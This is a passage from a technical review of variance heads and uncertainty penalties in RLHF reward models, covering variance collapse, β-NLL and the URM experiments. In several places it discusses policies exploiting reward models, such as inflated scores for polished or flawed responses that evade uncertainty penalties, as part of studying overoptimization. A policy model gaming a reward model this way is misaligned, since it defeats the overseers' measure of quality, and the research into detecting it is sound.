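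Fitting the variance on held-out residuals addresses the cause directly. In the least-squares example, fresh labels for the same inputs would give the correct variance of 1.6. Nix and Weigend proposed a version of this for small networks in 1994. Jordahn and colleagues adapted it to large ones by training the mean alone, freezing the network, and fitting linear variance heads on held-out data. On most of their datasets, this at least matched joint training followed by rescaling. For one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough to beat the jointly trained networks, although the training set was about 500 times larger. The method also worked on two chemistry models, each trained on 100 million molecules, for which retraining with a variance output would have been impractical.

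In their experiments, variance heads that read only the last layer often did worse than heads on earlier layers, and combining several layers generally worked best. Lou and colleagues' reward model uses the last hidden state. But the disadvantage may not carry over to language models, since all layers worked about equally well in one of the two chemistry models, which, like language models, is a transformer.

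Fitting the variance on held-out data uses up some labels, and it corrects the variance only for inputs similar to the held-out ones. A policy under optimization pressure soon produces inputs unlike those.

### Training for a single epoch

Variance collapse depends on training on the same labels repeatedly. Developers often train large reward models for only one epoch, a single pass over the data, which removes much of the problem. The first time a label appears, the network has not yet fit its noise, so the variance head learns from a residual much like the error on a held-out label.

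The 2025 paper by Wong-Toi and colleagues supports this reasoning, although it doesn't discuss reward models. It distinguishes the loss on a fixed dataset, which a flexible network can lower without limit, from the expected loss over all the labels annotators might give, which has a finite minimum if the labels are noisy. One pass over fresh data approximates training on the expected loss. The predicted variance may even be too large, because the variance head learns partly from errors in the mean that were corrected later in the epoch.

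The closest experimental evidence comes from Jordahn and colleagues' tests on two tabular datasets. They stopped training when the mean stopped improving on held-out data, which happened very early on these datasets. Rescaling the variances then made little difference. With the standard loss, the test score improved only from 0.68 to 0.55 on one dataset and from 3.43 to 3.38 on the other. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training ended before the networks could fit every label. These were small models trained on numerical tables, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

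Training for a single epoch offers less protection if the data contain repeats. If a dataset compares each response with several others, the network may train on the same response many times in one pass. Near-duplicate prompts have a similar effect. Noiseless labels also weaken this protection. In the synthetic experiments that use a gold model, the same response always gets the same score, so even the expected loss has no lower bound. A proxy that closely matches the gold scores will predict variances near zero after one epoch, and those variances are accurate only for responses like the training data.

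## How a variance head neglects hard examples

Variance collapse happens where the mean fits the training labels too closely. On examples that the mean fits badly, the Gaussian likelihood loss increases the predicted variance, which reduces those examples' influence on the mean. The mean can then stay wrong on them even if the network is capable of fitting them.

### The gradient in the mean

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is

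∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ².

The derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted mean μ is (μ − y)/σ², which is the derivative of squared error, ½(y − μ)², divided by the predicted variance σ². Training moves σ² toward the squared residual r², where r = y − μ. When σ² equals r², the size of the derivative is |r|/r², or 1/|r|, so an example with a larger error has a smaller effect on the mean.

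Suppose two training examples have residuals of 2 and 0.1, and their predicted variances have adapted to the squared residuals, 4 and 0.01. Under squared error, their pulls on the predicted mean are 2 and 0.1, so the badly fitted example has 20 times the influence of the well-fitted one. The likelihood loss divides each residual by its variance, which changes the pulls to 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.01 = 10 and reverses that ratio.

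Because all the examples share one network's weights, the larger gradients largely determine how those weights change. If each example had its own mean, a weak pull would only slow learning. The imbalance also reinforces itself. If the small residual halves to 0.05, that example's pull doubles to 20, while the other example keeps its large residual, large variance and weak pull.

The correct mean still gives the lowest expected loss, but gradient descent may never reach it.

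### A curve that the network failed to learn

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrated the failure on a curve that a small network should learn easily. The data were 1,000 points from y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with x between 0 and 12, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, a network with two hidden layers reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the likelihood loss, it still hadn't fitted part of the curve after 10 million. None of the other optimizer settings tested brought the root-mean-square error (RMSE) below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

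Seitzer and colleagues found that a variance head neglects hard examples partly because the network's internal features are nearly linear in x at the start of training. The network therefore learns the best straight line first, and its predicted variance grows to cover the waves that the line misses. The errors above and below the line cancel, so training does little to bend it.

The other cause is that the loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance. Once the network starts to fit the left end of the curve, the predicted variance there falls and those points dominate the training. A flat line through the wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001, so the same error can count up to 800 times more in the fitted part than in the unfitted part. This affects the mean in the same way as drawing the unfitted points less often. The effective probability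 of drawing a given point from the unfitted region fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

Seitzer and colleagues saw similar behavior in ObjectSlide, a simulated task in which a network predicts how an object will move when an agent acts on it. The likelihood loss produced very accurate predictions for easy cases and high variances for a long tail of difficult ones. They found that the neglected cases were the most important to predict correctly, because those cases contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

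### Reweighting the loss

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β). The gradient computation treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The gradient in the mean becomes

(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β).

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss, and setting it to 1 gives the same gradient in the mean as squared error. For the two examples above, the pulls on the mean are:

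| Loss | Residual of 2 | Residual of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (β = 0) | 0.5 | 10 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Squared error | 2 | 0.1 |

With β at 0.5, every example contributes a gradient of equal size to the predicted mean once its variance has adapted. The gradient with respect to the variance is multiplied by the same extra factor, so the best variance for a single label is still its squared residual.

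Seitzer and colleagues compared the losses on 12 standard regression datasets. In RMSE, the likelihood loss was statistically tied with the best method on 5 of them, β-NLL on 7 with β at 0.5 and on 9 with β at 1, and plain squared error on all 12. The table gives the RMSE on three of these datasets and on two simulated physical tasks:

| Data | Likelihood | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
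| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |

The yacht data, with only 308 examples, are an exception, since β-NLL made the mean worse there.

A better mean did not always come with a better variance. On the two simulated tasks, β-NLL with β = 0.5 also improved the log-likelihood (higher is better), from 8.0 to 9.3 and from 18.7 to 24.7. A Student-t loss raised it further, to 11.3 and 30.4, but gave less accurate means. On the task of estimating distances in photographs, β-NLL lowered the RMSE slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5 and say the right choice depends on the task.

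An unlucky starting point or too little training could also explain unstable results with the likelihood loss. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) tested both explanations on a standard dataset, using an R² score for how regularly the variance contracts. The score was 0.16 with ordinary training, 0.58 with the best of ten runs and 0.51 with longer training. β-NLL raised it to 0.95, which suggests the loss is the main cause. But the score measures stability, not the accuracy of the mean.

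### Separating the mean from the variance

Even with β at 1, the variance can affect the mean, because both outputs are computed from the same internal features and the variance's gradients change those features. The method of Stirn and colleagues also keeps these gradients from changing the shared features, so its mean is provably as accurate as that of a network without a variance head.

Stirn and colleagues demonstrated the problem on data that resemble a dataset with a few rare prompts. Of 500 training points, 498 had x between 2.5 and 7.5, and the other two were isolated at 0.5 and 9.5. A network that predicted only a mean fitted both isolated points. A network that also predicted variance, trained with the likelihood loss, quickly fitted the majority but made a large error at 9.5, raised the variance there and never corrected the mean. β-NLL with β at 0.5 reduced the problem but didn't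 eliminate it. With β at 1, the network fitted both isolated points, as it did with Stirn and colleagues' own method.

The likelihood loss matched the most accurate mean predictions on only 1 of 11 standard datasets. β-NLL matched them on 7 with β at 0.5 and on 6 with β at 1, and separated gradients matched them on all 11. The difference was large on the naval data, where the RMSE was 0.53 with the likelihood loss and 0.025 with separated gradients, with labels scaled to a variance of 1. Separated gradients can't improve on the accuracy of a mean-only network, but β-NLL sometimes does. On one gene-silencing dataset, its RMSE was 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the mean-only network.

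*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives uncertain examples more weight than squared error does. It multiplies the squared error by 1 + w·σ, where w is larger for rarer labels. If w is 1, the two examples from before pull with strengths of 6 and 0.11. Combined with a change to how the network learns its features, this weighting gave the lowest errors on rare labels by two of three measures, on two datasets of people's ages and one of viral proteins. But σ is also large where the labels are noisy, so in a reward model this weighting would give extra weight to responses that annotators disagree about, where the mean may already be right.

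### Training the mean first

Nix and Weigend (1994) recommended a simpler solution, holding the variance constant until the network has learned the mean. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) showed that this warm-up fixes the sine-wave failure.

A small example shows how this failure happens. Half of the labels come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and half from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model can use a separate variance for each half but only one mean for both. Squared error has a single minimum, at 3.5. The likelihood loss has two, near 2 and near 5, and at each the model fits one half and assigns a large variance to the other. The average loss is about 0.70 at 2 and −0.10 at 5, so a model that starts near 2 can get stuck in the worse solution. A network has many more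 such local minima, and starting from a sensible mean makes it less likely to get stuck in one.

When the mean and the variance shared one regularization strength, the warm-up reduced the RMSE from 8.87 to 1.00 on the yacht data and from 2.20 to 0.85 on the energy data. With separate strengths and no warm-up, the RMSE was 3.31 on the yacht data and 0.47 on the energy data, so regularization can prevent much of the same error. On several other datasets, neither change made much difference. Sluijterman and colleagues also found that neither freezing the mean after the warm-up nor continuing to train both outputs was clearly better.

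### When a low weight is right

Dividing by the variance is useful when the variance reflects label noise. Suppose two labels measure the same quantity, with noise variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5, and weighting each label by its inverse variance reduces this to 0.9. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on already having a good estimate of the mean, because otherwise the loss favors examples the network happens to fit well over examples with little noise.

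In *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate how far a picture had been rotated. The labels contained real noise, with a standard deviation that ranged from 1 to 100 degrees depending on what the picture showed. On pictures of clothing, the RMSE was 20.1 degrees with the likelihood loss, 23.5 with β at 0.5 and 25.5 with β at 1. Raising β moved the loss toward squared error, which made the predicted mean worse because it gave the noisiest labels more weight.

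Separated gradients did worst, with an RMSE of 51.8 degrees, about the same as guessing zero for every picture. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof compares the method with a mean-only network trained in the same way, and the mean-only network in this experiment used a different form of regularization. A related test on handwritten digits showed another drawback. The noise depended on which digit the picture showed, but the mean didn't, so training features only for the mean did little to make them represent the digit. A simple classifier identified the digit correctly from these features 51% of the time, compared with 72% for β-NLL with β at 0.5 and 77% for the researchers' own method.

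That method makes two changes. First, the network outputs the natural parameters of the normal distribution, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), instead of the mean and variance. The gradient with respect to the first output is then μ − y, with no division by the variance. Second, it sets a separate regularization strength for each layer during training, using an approximation to the probability of the data averaged over plausible network weights. This requires no validation data and also gives an estimate of model uncertainty.

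The regularization appears to matter more than the choice of outputs. On the clothing pictures, it reduced the RMSE of a network with the usual outputs from 20.1 to 18.3 degrees. A network with natural parameters had an RMSE of 18.1 degrees with the same regularization, but 24.3 when a conventional search chose the regularization. On eight standard datasets, the regularized networks had the best or tied for best log-likelihood on six with the usual outputs and on five with natural parameters, compared with one for β-NLL. Immer and colleagues conclude that earlier methods lacked principled regularization.

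### Hard prompts in a reward model

None of these experiments involved a reward model, and the problem may be smaller in large networks. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not observe it. On their ten molecular properties, average errors with the likelihood loss were at most about 7% larger than those of mean-only networks, and on some properties they were smaller. These networks trained until the mean stopped improving, whereas a reward model that trains for one epoch has less time to recover on examples it neglected early. But the reward model starts from a pretrained language model with rich features, so it is less likely to begin with something like a straight-line fit.

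If neglect occurs, it should mainly affect prompts where quality is hard to judge, such as requests for long proofs, and kinds of prompt that are rare in the training data. These two disadvantages multiply, because in the theory of Wong-Toi and colleagues the data's pull on the predicted mean is proportional to the data's density divided by the predicted variance. A kind of prompt with a tenth of the data and ten times the predicted variance would have a hundredth of the pull for the same error.

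A calibration check would not reveal the neglect, because the high predicted variance matches the large errors. A developer could detect it by training the same network on squared error alone and comparing the two networks' mean predictions on hard prompts.

One might reply that the neglect does little harm, since a high variance on hard prompts is the warning that an uncertainty penalty needs. The earlier example of correct and flawed proofs, with true scores of 8 and 2, shows when this is true. Suppose that the reward model again predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 9 for every proof, but this time because it neglected a difference that it could have learned. For each prompt, the developer chooses between one proof and a response that admits failure, which has a true and predicted score of 4 and almost no variance. A penalty of half the variance lowers every proof to 0.5, so the admission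 always wins. Without the penalty, the proof always wins. An accurate mean would select the proof only when it is correct. The average true quality of the chosen responses is then:

| Share of proofs that are correct | Neglected mean, no penalty | Neglected mean, with penalty | Accurate mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

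The warning is useful when almost all the proofs are flawed, which could happen under optimization pressure if flawed proofs are easier to write. The penalty then does nearly as well as an accurate mean. But once more than a third of the proofs are correct, the penalty does more harm than good and also teaches the policy to stop attempting proofs. If every candidate is a proof, the penalty lowers all their scores equally, so the choice between them remains arbitrary.

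The reply is stronger where better training could not improve the mean, either because the network lacks the capacity or because annotators disagree. For neglected examples, the developer can have both a good mean and a warning, because a reward model trained with a warm-up or with β-NLL still has a variance head that can flag any remaining errors.

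## Predicted variance on inputs unlike the training data

The Gaussian likelihood loss is an average over the training examples, so the predicted variance affects it only at those inputs. Two reward models that output the same means and variances for every training response have the same loss, even if one predicts a variance of 0.1 and the other 10 for a response in an unfamiliar style. The variance predicted for the unfamiliar response depends on how the network extrapolates, which depends on its architecture, starting weights and regularization.

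### A linear head on the hidden state

The simplest variance head takes the language model's last hidden state h and computes a weighted sum w·h with learned weights w. It then converts the sum into a positive number:

s² = softplus(w·h), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The softplus function is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

Suppose that an unfamiliar response has the same hidden state as a familiar one, plus a new feature u that never occurred in training. The feature changes the weighted sum by w·u, which equals the length of w times the length of u times the cosine of the angle between them. The variance therefore rises if the angle is below 90°, falls if it is above 90°, and stays the same at exactly 90°. Here is a case with three dimensions, where w is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the familiar response has a weighted sum of 0.5:

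| New feature | Angle with w | Weighted sum | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 37° | 2.9 | 2.95 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 127° | −1.3 | 0.24 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 90° | 0.5 | 0.97 |

The three new features move the response equally far from the familiar one, but only one raises the variance. Doubling the second feature to (0, 6, 0) makes the response even less familiar but lowers the variance to 0.04. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a head of this form depends on the hidden state through a single projection, so it can't represent a variance that grows in every direction away from the training data.

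Most directions in a real hidden state are nearly at right angles to w. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/64, so a random feature of length 3 would change the variance of 0.97 by only about 0.03. Training doesn't correct this, because each gradient step changes w by a weighted sum of the hidden states in the batch. If a feature is at right angles to all of those hidden states, the weight on it stays at its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the developer uses weight decay.

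A variance head with more layers could represent a variance that grows in every direction, but the loss doesn't train it to do so. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Outside the training range, the output of such a network quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin. Along each direction, the variance output before the softplus would therefore keep rising, keep falling or stay flat, much like the linear head's.

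The proof covers only ReLU networks, but many language models use smooth alternatives such as GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against guessing how a network of these units behaves from a single unit. One GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but a GELU network diverged on both sides.

### A curve with growing noise

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, demonstrated the problem on a simple curve. Their data were 500 points from

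y = x·sin(x) + 0.3·ε₁ + 0.3·x·ε₂,

with x between 0 and 10, and with ε₁ and ε₂ as independent standard normal noise. The standard deviation of the total noise grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3 at x = 10. They fitted one network for the mean and another for the variance by maximum likelihood. Within the data range, the mean was almost perfect but the variance was much too small. Outside the range, the mean was wrong and the variance did not rise to reflect it.

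They proposed four repairs:

- Build each training batch from groups of neighboring points, because an isolated point can't determine both a mean and a variance. Reweighting the points corrects for the uneven sampling.
- Never update the mean and the variance at the same time.
- Predict a distribution over variances instead of a single value, which turns the normal likelihood into a Student-t likelihood.
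- Make the variance return to a preset value η far from the data.

The last of these is the only one aimed directly at extrapolation. The method stores a set of points that represent the training data and measures the distance δ from a new input to the nearest one. The final variance is

(1 − m(δ)) · σ² + m(δ) · η,

where σ² is the network's own prediction and the weight m rises from about 0.001 at zero distance to 1 far away. If the network predicts 0.5 and η is 10, the final variance is about 0.51 at a stored point, 5.25 where m reaches one half, and nearly 10 far from all the stored points. The designer chooses η in advance, so the method imposes a high variance on unfamiliar inputs instead of learning it.

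On the curve, the combined method was the only one of six that followed the growing noise, avoided underestimating it and predicted a high variance outside the data. The alternatives included an ensemble and a Gaussian process, which is a classical model with built-in uncertainty estimates. Detlefsen and colleagues also tested the methods on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where the spread across years gives a known variance. The combined method had the smallest error, with the ensemble and the Gaussian process close behind, while the plain variance network severely underestimated the spread.

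On 13 standard datasets, the combined method had the best log-likelihood on 10, and the plain network had the worst on all 13. The mean predictions were about equally accurate, so the gain came from the variance. However, these benchmarks draw their training and test points from the same data, so they hardly test extrapolation. When the researchers added the repairs one at a time on four datasets, the neighborhood batches and the distribution over variances helped most.

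### A prior over the precision

Stirn and Knowles reran this method and got much worse results. On all ten of their standard datasets, the method's log-likelihood was below that of a plain variance network. On the concrete data, for example, the 2019 paper reported −4.23 for the plain network and −1.78 for the combined method, while the rerun gave −3.06 and −3.66. They also found a bug in the code for the original curve, where the log-variance term lacked its factor of ½. Without that factor, the best variance for a given residual is half what it should be, which may explain part of the shortfall within the data range but would not explain why the variance failed to rise outside it.

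Their own approach treats the precision, 1/σ², as an unknown quantity. For each input, the network outputs a gamma distribution q over possible precisions λ, and training maximizes

E_q[log N(y | μ, λ)] − KL(q(λ | x) ‖ p(λ)),

summed over the training examples. The first term rewards a good fit to the label. The second penalizes distance from a prior p, which discourages the extreme precisions that occur in variance collapse.

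They tested several priors on a similar curve, training on x between 0 and 10 and predicting from −4 to 14. Only two priors, a fixed gamma distribution and a mixture of fixed gamma distributions with weights that depend on x, consistently gave a variance above the true one outside the training range. No other method did, including the one from Detlefsen and colleagues. But they had fitted the fixed gamma distribution to the true precisions, which a developer wouldn't know. Both successful priors also overestimated the variance on parts of the training range, and neither had the best likelihood on any of the ten datasets. A version that learned the parameters of the mixture had the best likelihood on five, but it did not reliably raise the variance outside the training range.

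The KL term, like the likelihood, applies only at training inputs, so even with a good prior, the variance elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates.

Making the predicted variance return to a preset value far from the training data constrains it there, but this requires a meaningful measure of distance. Detlefsen and colleagues warned that ordinary distances are often not meaningful in high dimensions. When Stirn and Knowles applied the method to small pictures of clothing, it learned to put all the weight on the preset variance of 10, although the pixel values ranged only from 0 to 1. If the same happened in a reward model, every response would have the same predicted variance, and an uncertainty penalty would not change the ranking.

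### Variance heads on new datasets

More recent tests show that variance heads can detect unfamiliar data, but not dependably. Jordahn and colleagues trained networks on molecules from one dataset, QM9, and checked whether the predicted variance was higher for molecules from another, Alchemy. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover ten molecular properties, with a separate network for each:

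| Variance head | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly with the likelihood loss | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Trained jointly with separated gradients | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Linear, last layer, fitted on held-out data | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Linear, all layers, fitted on held-out data | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The molecules were the same for every property, so how unfamiliar they appeared depended on which property the network had learned to predict. Reading all of the network's layers helped here too.

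Heads with more informative variances on familiar molecules were not always better at detecting unfamiliar ones. On the four properties where the jointly trained heads gave nearly constant variances for familiar molecules, they still separated the two datasets with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.93. An ensemble of heads fitted on held-out data had informative variances and a better likelihood on familiar molecules, but its AUROC on these properties was only 0.71 to 0.72.

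*ReVar3R* (2026) found a similar mismatch in networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. It compared a trained evidential head with an estimate based on how the output changes when the input is perturbed. The trained head predicted the size of errors better on all five datasets. But on outdoor scenes far from its training data, it ranked errors less well: its rank correlation was 0.44, against 0.69 for the perturbation method. A correlation of 0.44 is still useful, and the perturbation method takes about ten times as much computation.

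### New subjects and hidden defects

A reward model can encounter two kinds of unfamiliar input. One is a new subject or language, such as a legal question in Japanese for a reward model trained on English chat. The other is a response in a familiar form with a defect the reward model doesn't represent, such as a neatly written proof with one invalid step.

Tests of reward models have mostly used new subjects and languages. Sun and colleagues, for example, compared chat with mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, although they measured uncertainty by the overlap between predicted score distributions, not by the variance itself. Success on such a test is fairly easy to explain, because pretraining gives the language model clear internal features for language and subject, and the variance head only needs to weight them suitably.

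A hidden defect in an input may not produce a feature that distinguishes it from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance in this feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Even with features from networks trained on a much larger image collection, a linear classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar images could not fully separate them from familiar ones. They also found that the features most useful for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

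If two responses have the same hidden state, a variance head must give them the same variance, however much they differ in quality. The earlier reward model can't distinguish correct proofs, which score 8, from flawed ones, which score 2. If only 1% of its training proofs are flawed, its best prediction for every proof is a mean of 7.94 and a variance of 0.36, which is perfectly calibrated on held-out data. If the policy later writes only flawed proofs, the predicted variance stays at 0.36 while the average squared error rises to 35, about 100 times as large.

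Detecting a new subject also does little to help choose between responses to the same prompt. If every candidate is in Japanese, the penalty lowers all their scores by a similar amount, as it did when every candidate was a proof. The penalty affects the choice only when some candidates are unfamiliar and others aren't, for instance if one response switches language.

Real reward models have defects that affect familiar-looking responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem that scored at the 99.8th percentile despite being wrong. A separate detector flagged the answer as unfamiliar, but probably because the answer ignored the required format, so the detector might have missed a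 wrong answer in the right format.

Other evidence suggests that bad responses can be easier to detect. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which compresses the model's representation while keeping what helps predict preferences. They measured how far each response lay, in this representation, from the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers.

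This shows that the choice of representation matters, and that exploitation of a reward model can often be detected. But Miao and colleagues measured distance across the whole compressed representation, while a linear variance head uses a single direction. They also used GPT-4 to identify the exploitative responses, so the result covers only defects that another language model could recognize.

A more direct test would be to insert one error into each of many correct responses and keep the pairs for which the reward model's mean barely changes. The mean doesn't reflect the errors in these pairs, so a useful variance head would have to predict a higher variance for the flawed version.

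## Reward models that learn a variance from scores

The Gaussian likelihood loss needs numerical labels, so reward models trained on ratings are the simplest case. The main example is the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM), which Lou and colleagues published in October 2024 and revised in 2025. They built two 8-billion-parameter versions by training existing reward models, Skywork-RM and FsfairX-RM, for one epoch on rated responses.

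URM predicts a mean and a variance for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of the attribute scores and the uncertainty as an unweighted sum of the five variances.

This plain sum differs from the variance of the reward because it leaves out the attributes' weights. If the attributes are independent, as URM assumes, the variance of the reward is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of the attribute's weight. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 0.2, while verbosity has a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 2. The plain sum is 2.2, but the variance of the weighted score is about 0.18. A response can therefore count as uncertain because of an attribute that barely affects its reward.

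### Consensus ratings

The ratings come from a public dataset described in *HelpSteer2* (2024). It contains 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Up to five annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on every attribute. The dataset includes only the ratings of the three annotators who agreed most, and excludes samples on which even those three were too far apart.

This cleaning makes the mean easier to learn, but it removes many of the minority ratings that the variance head would learn from. Suppose 80% of people would give a response 0 and 20% would give it 4. Individual ratings then have a variance of 2.56. If five people rate the response, the three who agree most always come from the majority of those five, so the label is 4 only when at least three of them chose 4. That happens 6% of the time, and the variance of the label is only 0.87. If people are instead split evenly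 between 0 and 4, the label is equally likely to be either, and its variance is 4, the same as for individual ratings.

### Two losses

Lou and colleagues trained URM in two ways. One is the Gaussian likelihood loss. The other draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating R. The sampled score is μ + σα, where α is a draw from a standard normal distribution, so the expected loss is

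E[(μ + σα − R)²] = (μ − R)² + 2σ(μ − R)·E[α] + σ²·E[α²] = (μ − R)² + σ²,

because α has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The term σ² doesn't depend on the rating, so the loss is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the annotators said.

Under the likelihood loss, the variance follows the squared residual, so it collapses only where the mean fits the labels too closely. The sampled squared error loss lowers the variance everywhere. For the contested response from earlier, which half of the annotators rated 2 and half rated 8, the variance that minimizes the loss is 9 under the likelihood loss and zero under the sampled squared error loss.

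The derivative of the sampled loss with respect to log σ is 2σ², so the gradient pushing σ down weakens as σ shrinks. Lou and colleagues found that σ fell to about 0.01 with this loss, while the likelihood loss kept what they call a reasonable variance for all attributes. When σ is 0.01, the five variances add up to 0.0005, and a penalty of half that would have no practical effect on ratings from 0 to 4.

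Lou and colleagues suggest that the collapsed σ instead indicates how familiar an input is. This is somewhat plausible because the loss lowers σ only at the training inputs and might leave it higher elsewhere. But a network can lower σ on all its training responses by using features that nearly every response shares, which would lower σ on unfamiliar responses too. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for their own experiments on uncertainty.

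### A benchmark that ignores the variance

RewardBench, the benchmark that Lou and colleagues used, contains 2,985 comparisons and counts how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher. They compared both losses with a head that predicts only a mean:

| Reward model | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Mean only | 92.0 | 88.3 |
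| Mean and variance, likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and variance, sampled squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The version with the collapsed variance scored highest on RewardBench from both starting points. RewardBench uses only the reward model's scores, so a useless variance doesn't lower the result. Lou and colleagues attribute the version's lead to the random sampling, which they think makes the reward model more robust.

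Some of the sampled loss's 1.2-point lead over the likelihood version may come from weight averaging. The sampled-loss model averages the weights of two models trained with different random seeds. The likelihood version was not averaged, because averaging made it worse. The likelihood version was only slightly less accurate than the mean-only head, by 0.3 points when trained from one starting model and 0.7 from the other.

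A developer who chose by benchmark score would get the version without a usable variance. This is also the version Lou and colleagues released. Their Hugging Face model card describes training by sampled regression.

URM's scores were strong for its size in 2024, but newer reward models have since scored higher. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 66.1 for URM on a newer set of benchmarks, compared with 76.9 for Skywork-Reward-V2, which also has 8 billion parameters.

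### Multiplication problems as unfamiliar data

To test whether the likelihood version predicts a higher variance for unfamiliar inputs, Lou and colleagues gave it multiplication problems with randomly generated numbers. They reasoned that language models are poor at arithmetic and would not have seen these numbers in training. The model predicted a much larger variance for these problems than for examples from the rating dataset.

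This is evidence that the variance can rise outside the training data, but the test was easy because a response that consists only of a number looks nothing like a chat response. The network could distinguish the two without assessing whether the answer is right. The answers in all three multiplication examples that the paper prints are correct, so the test does not show that the variance is higher where a score is wrong.

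The choice of familiar examples also made a clear result more likely. Lou and colleagues took them from the training data and chose ones with consistent scores. A variance head trained by likelihood should output small variances for such examples even if it has learned nothing about unfamiliar inputs.

In a second test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues removed the responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and measured how often the reward model ranked the rest correctly. Accuracy was higher among low-uncertainty responses. This supports using the variance as a filter on data similar to the training data, where variance heads usually do best.

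### Training policies with the variance

Lou and colleagues also used URM to train policies. Their first experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. In each round, the policy generated several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them to create the pairs.

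When URM was used with all the pairs, the policy got worse. With only the less uncertain half, the policy did better than one trained with a reward model designed to match the starting policy. The improvement over using all the pairs is substantial, but there was no comparison with a random half. Discarding half the data also reduces training in each round, which can itself limit overoptimization. Comparing with a random half would separate this effect from the effect of selecting less uncertain pairs.

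The second experiment used PPO and penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons against the starting policy. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave higher win rates, and 50 gave the highest. Lou and colleagues suggest that the lower thresholds left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

These thresholds are surprisingly high. Ratings between 0 and 4 can't have a variance above 4, so the total for five attributes can't exceed 20. If the thresholds are in the same units as the ratings, a threshold of 50 penalizes only responses whose predicted variance is larger than annotator disagreement could produce. The head could reach such values only by extrapolating. That would be mildly encouraging, because it would mean the predicted variance rose on some of the policy's unusual responses. But those responses may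 have been obviously broken text, which is easier to detect than a plausible answer with a hidden error.

Lou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in both experiments and showed it each pair of responses in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. But GPT-4 and the reward model could still be biased toward the same kinds of writing. The instructions told GPT-4 to score understanding, helpfulness, language and safety separately, and described good language as fluent, full and elegant. A polished response could receive an inflated reward and also win GPT-4's comparison, so the win rates may miss some overoptimization.

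Lou and colleagues did not check the variance on the trained policies' responses. The PPO policy may therefore have stayed below the threshold partly by producing responses that received inflated scores with a small variance.

### An ensemble of three

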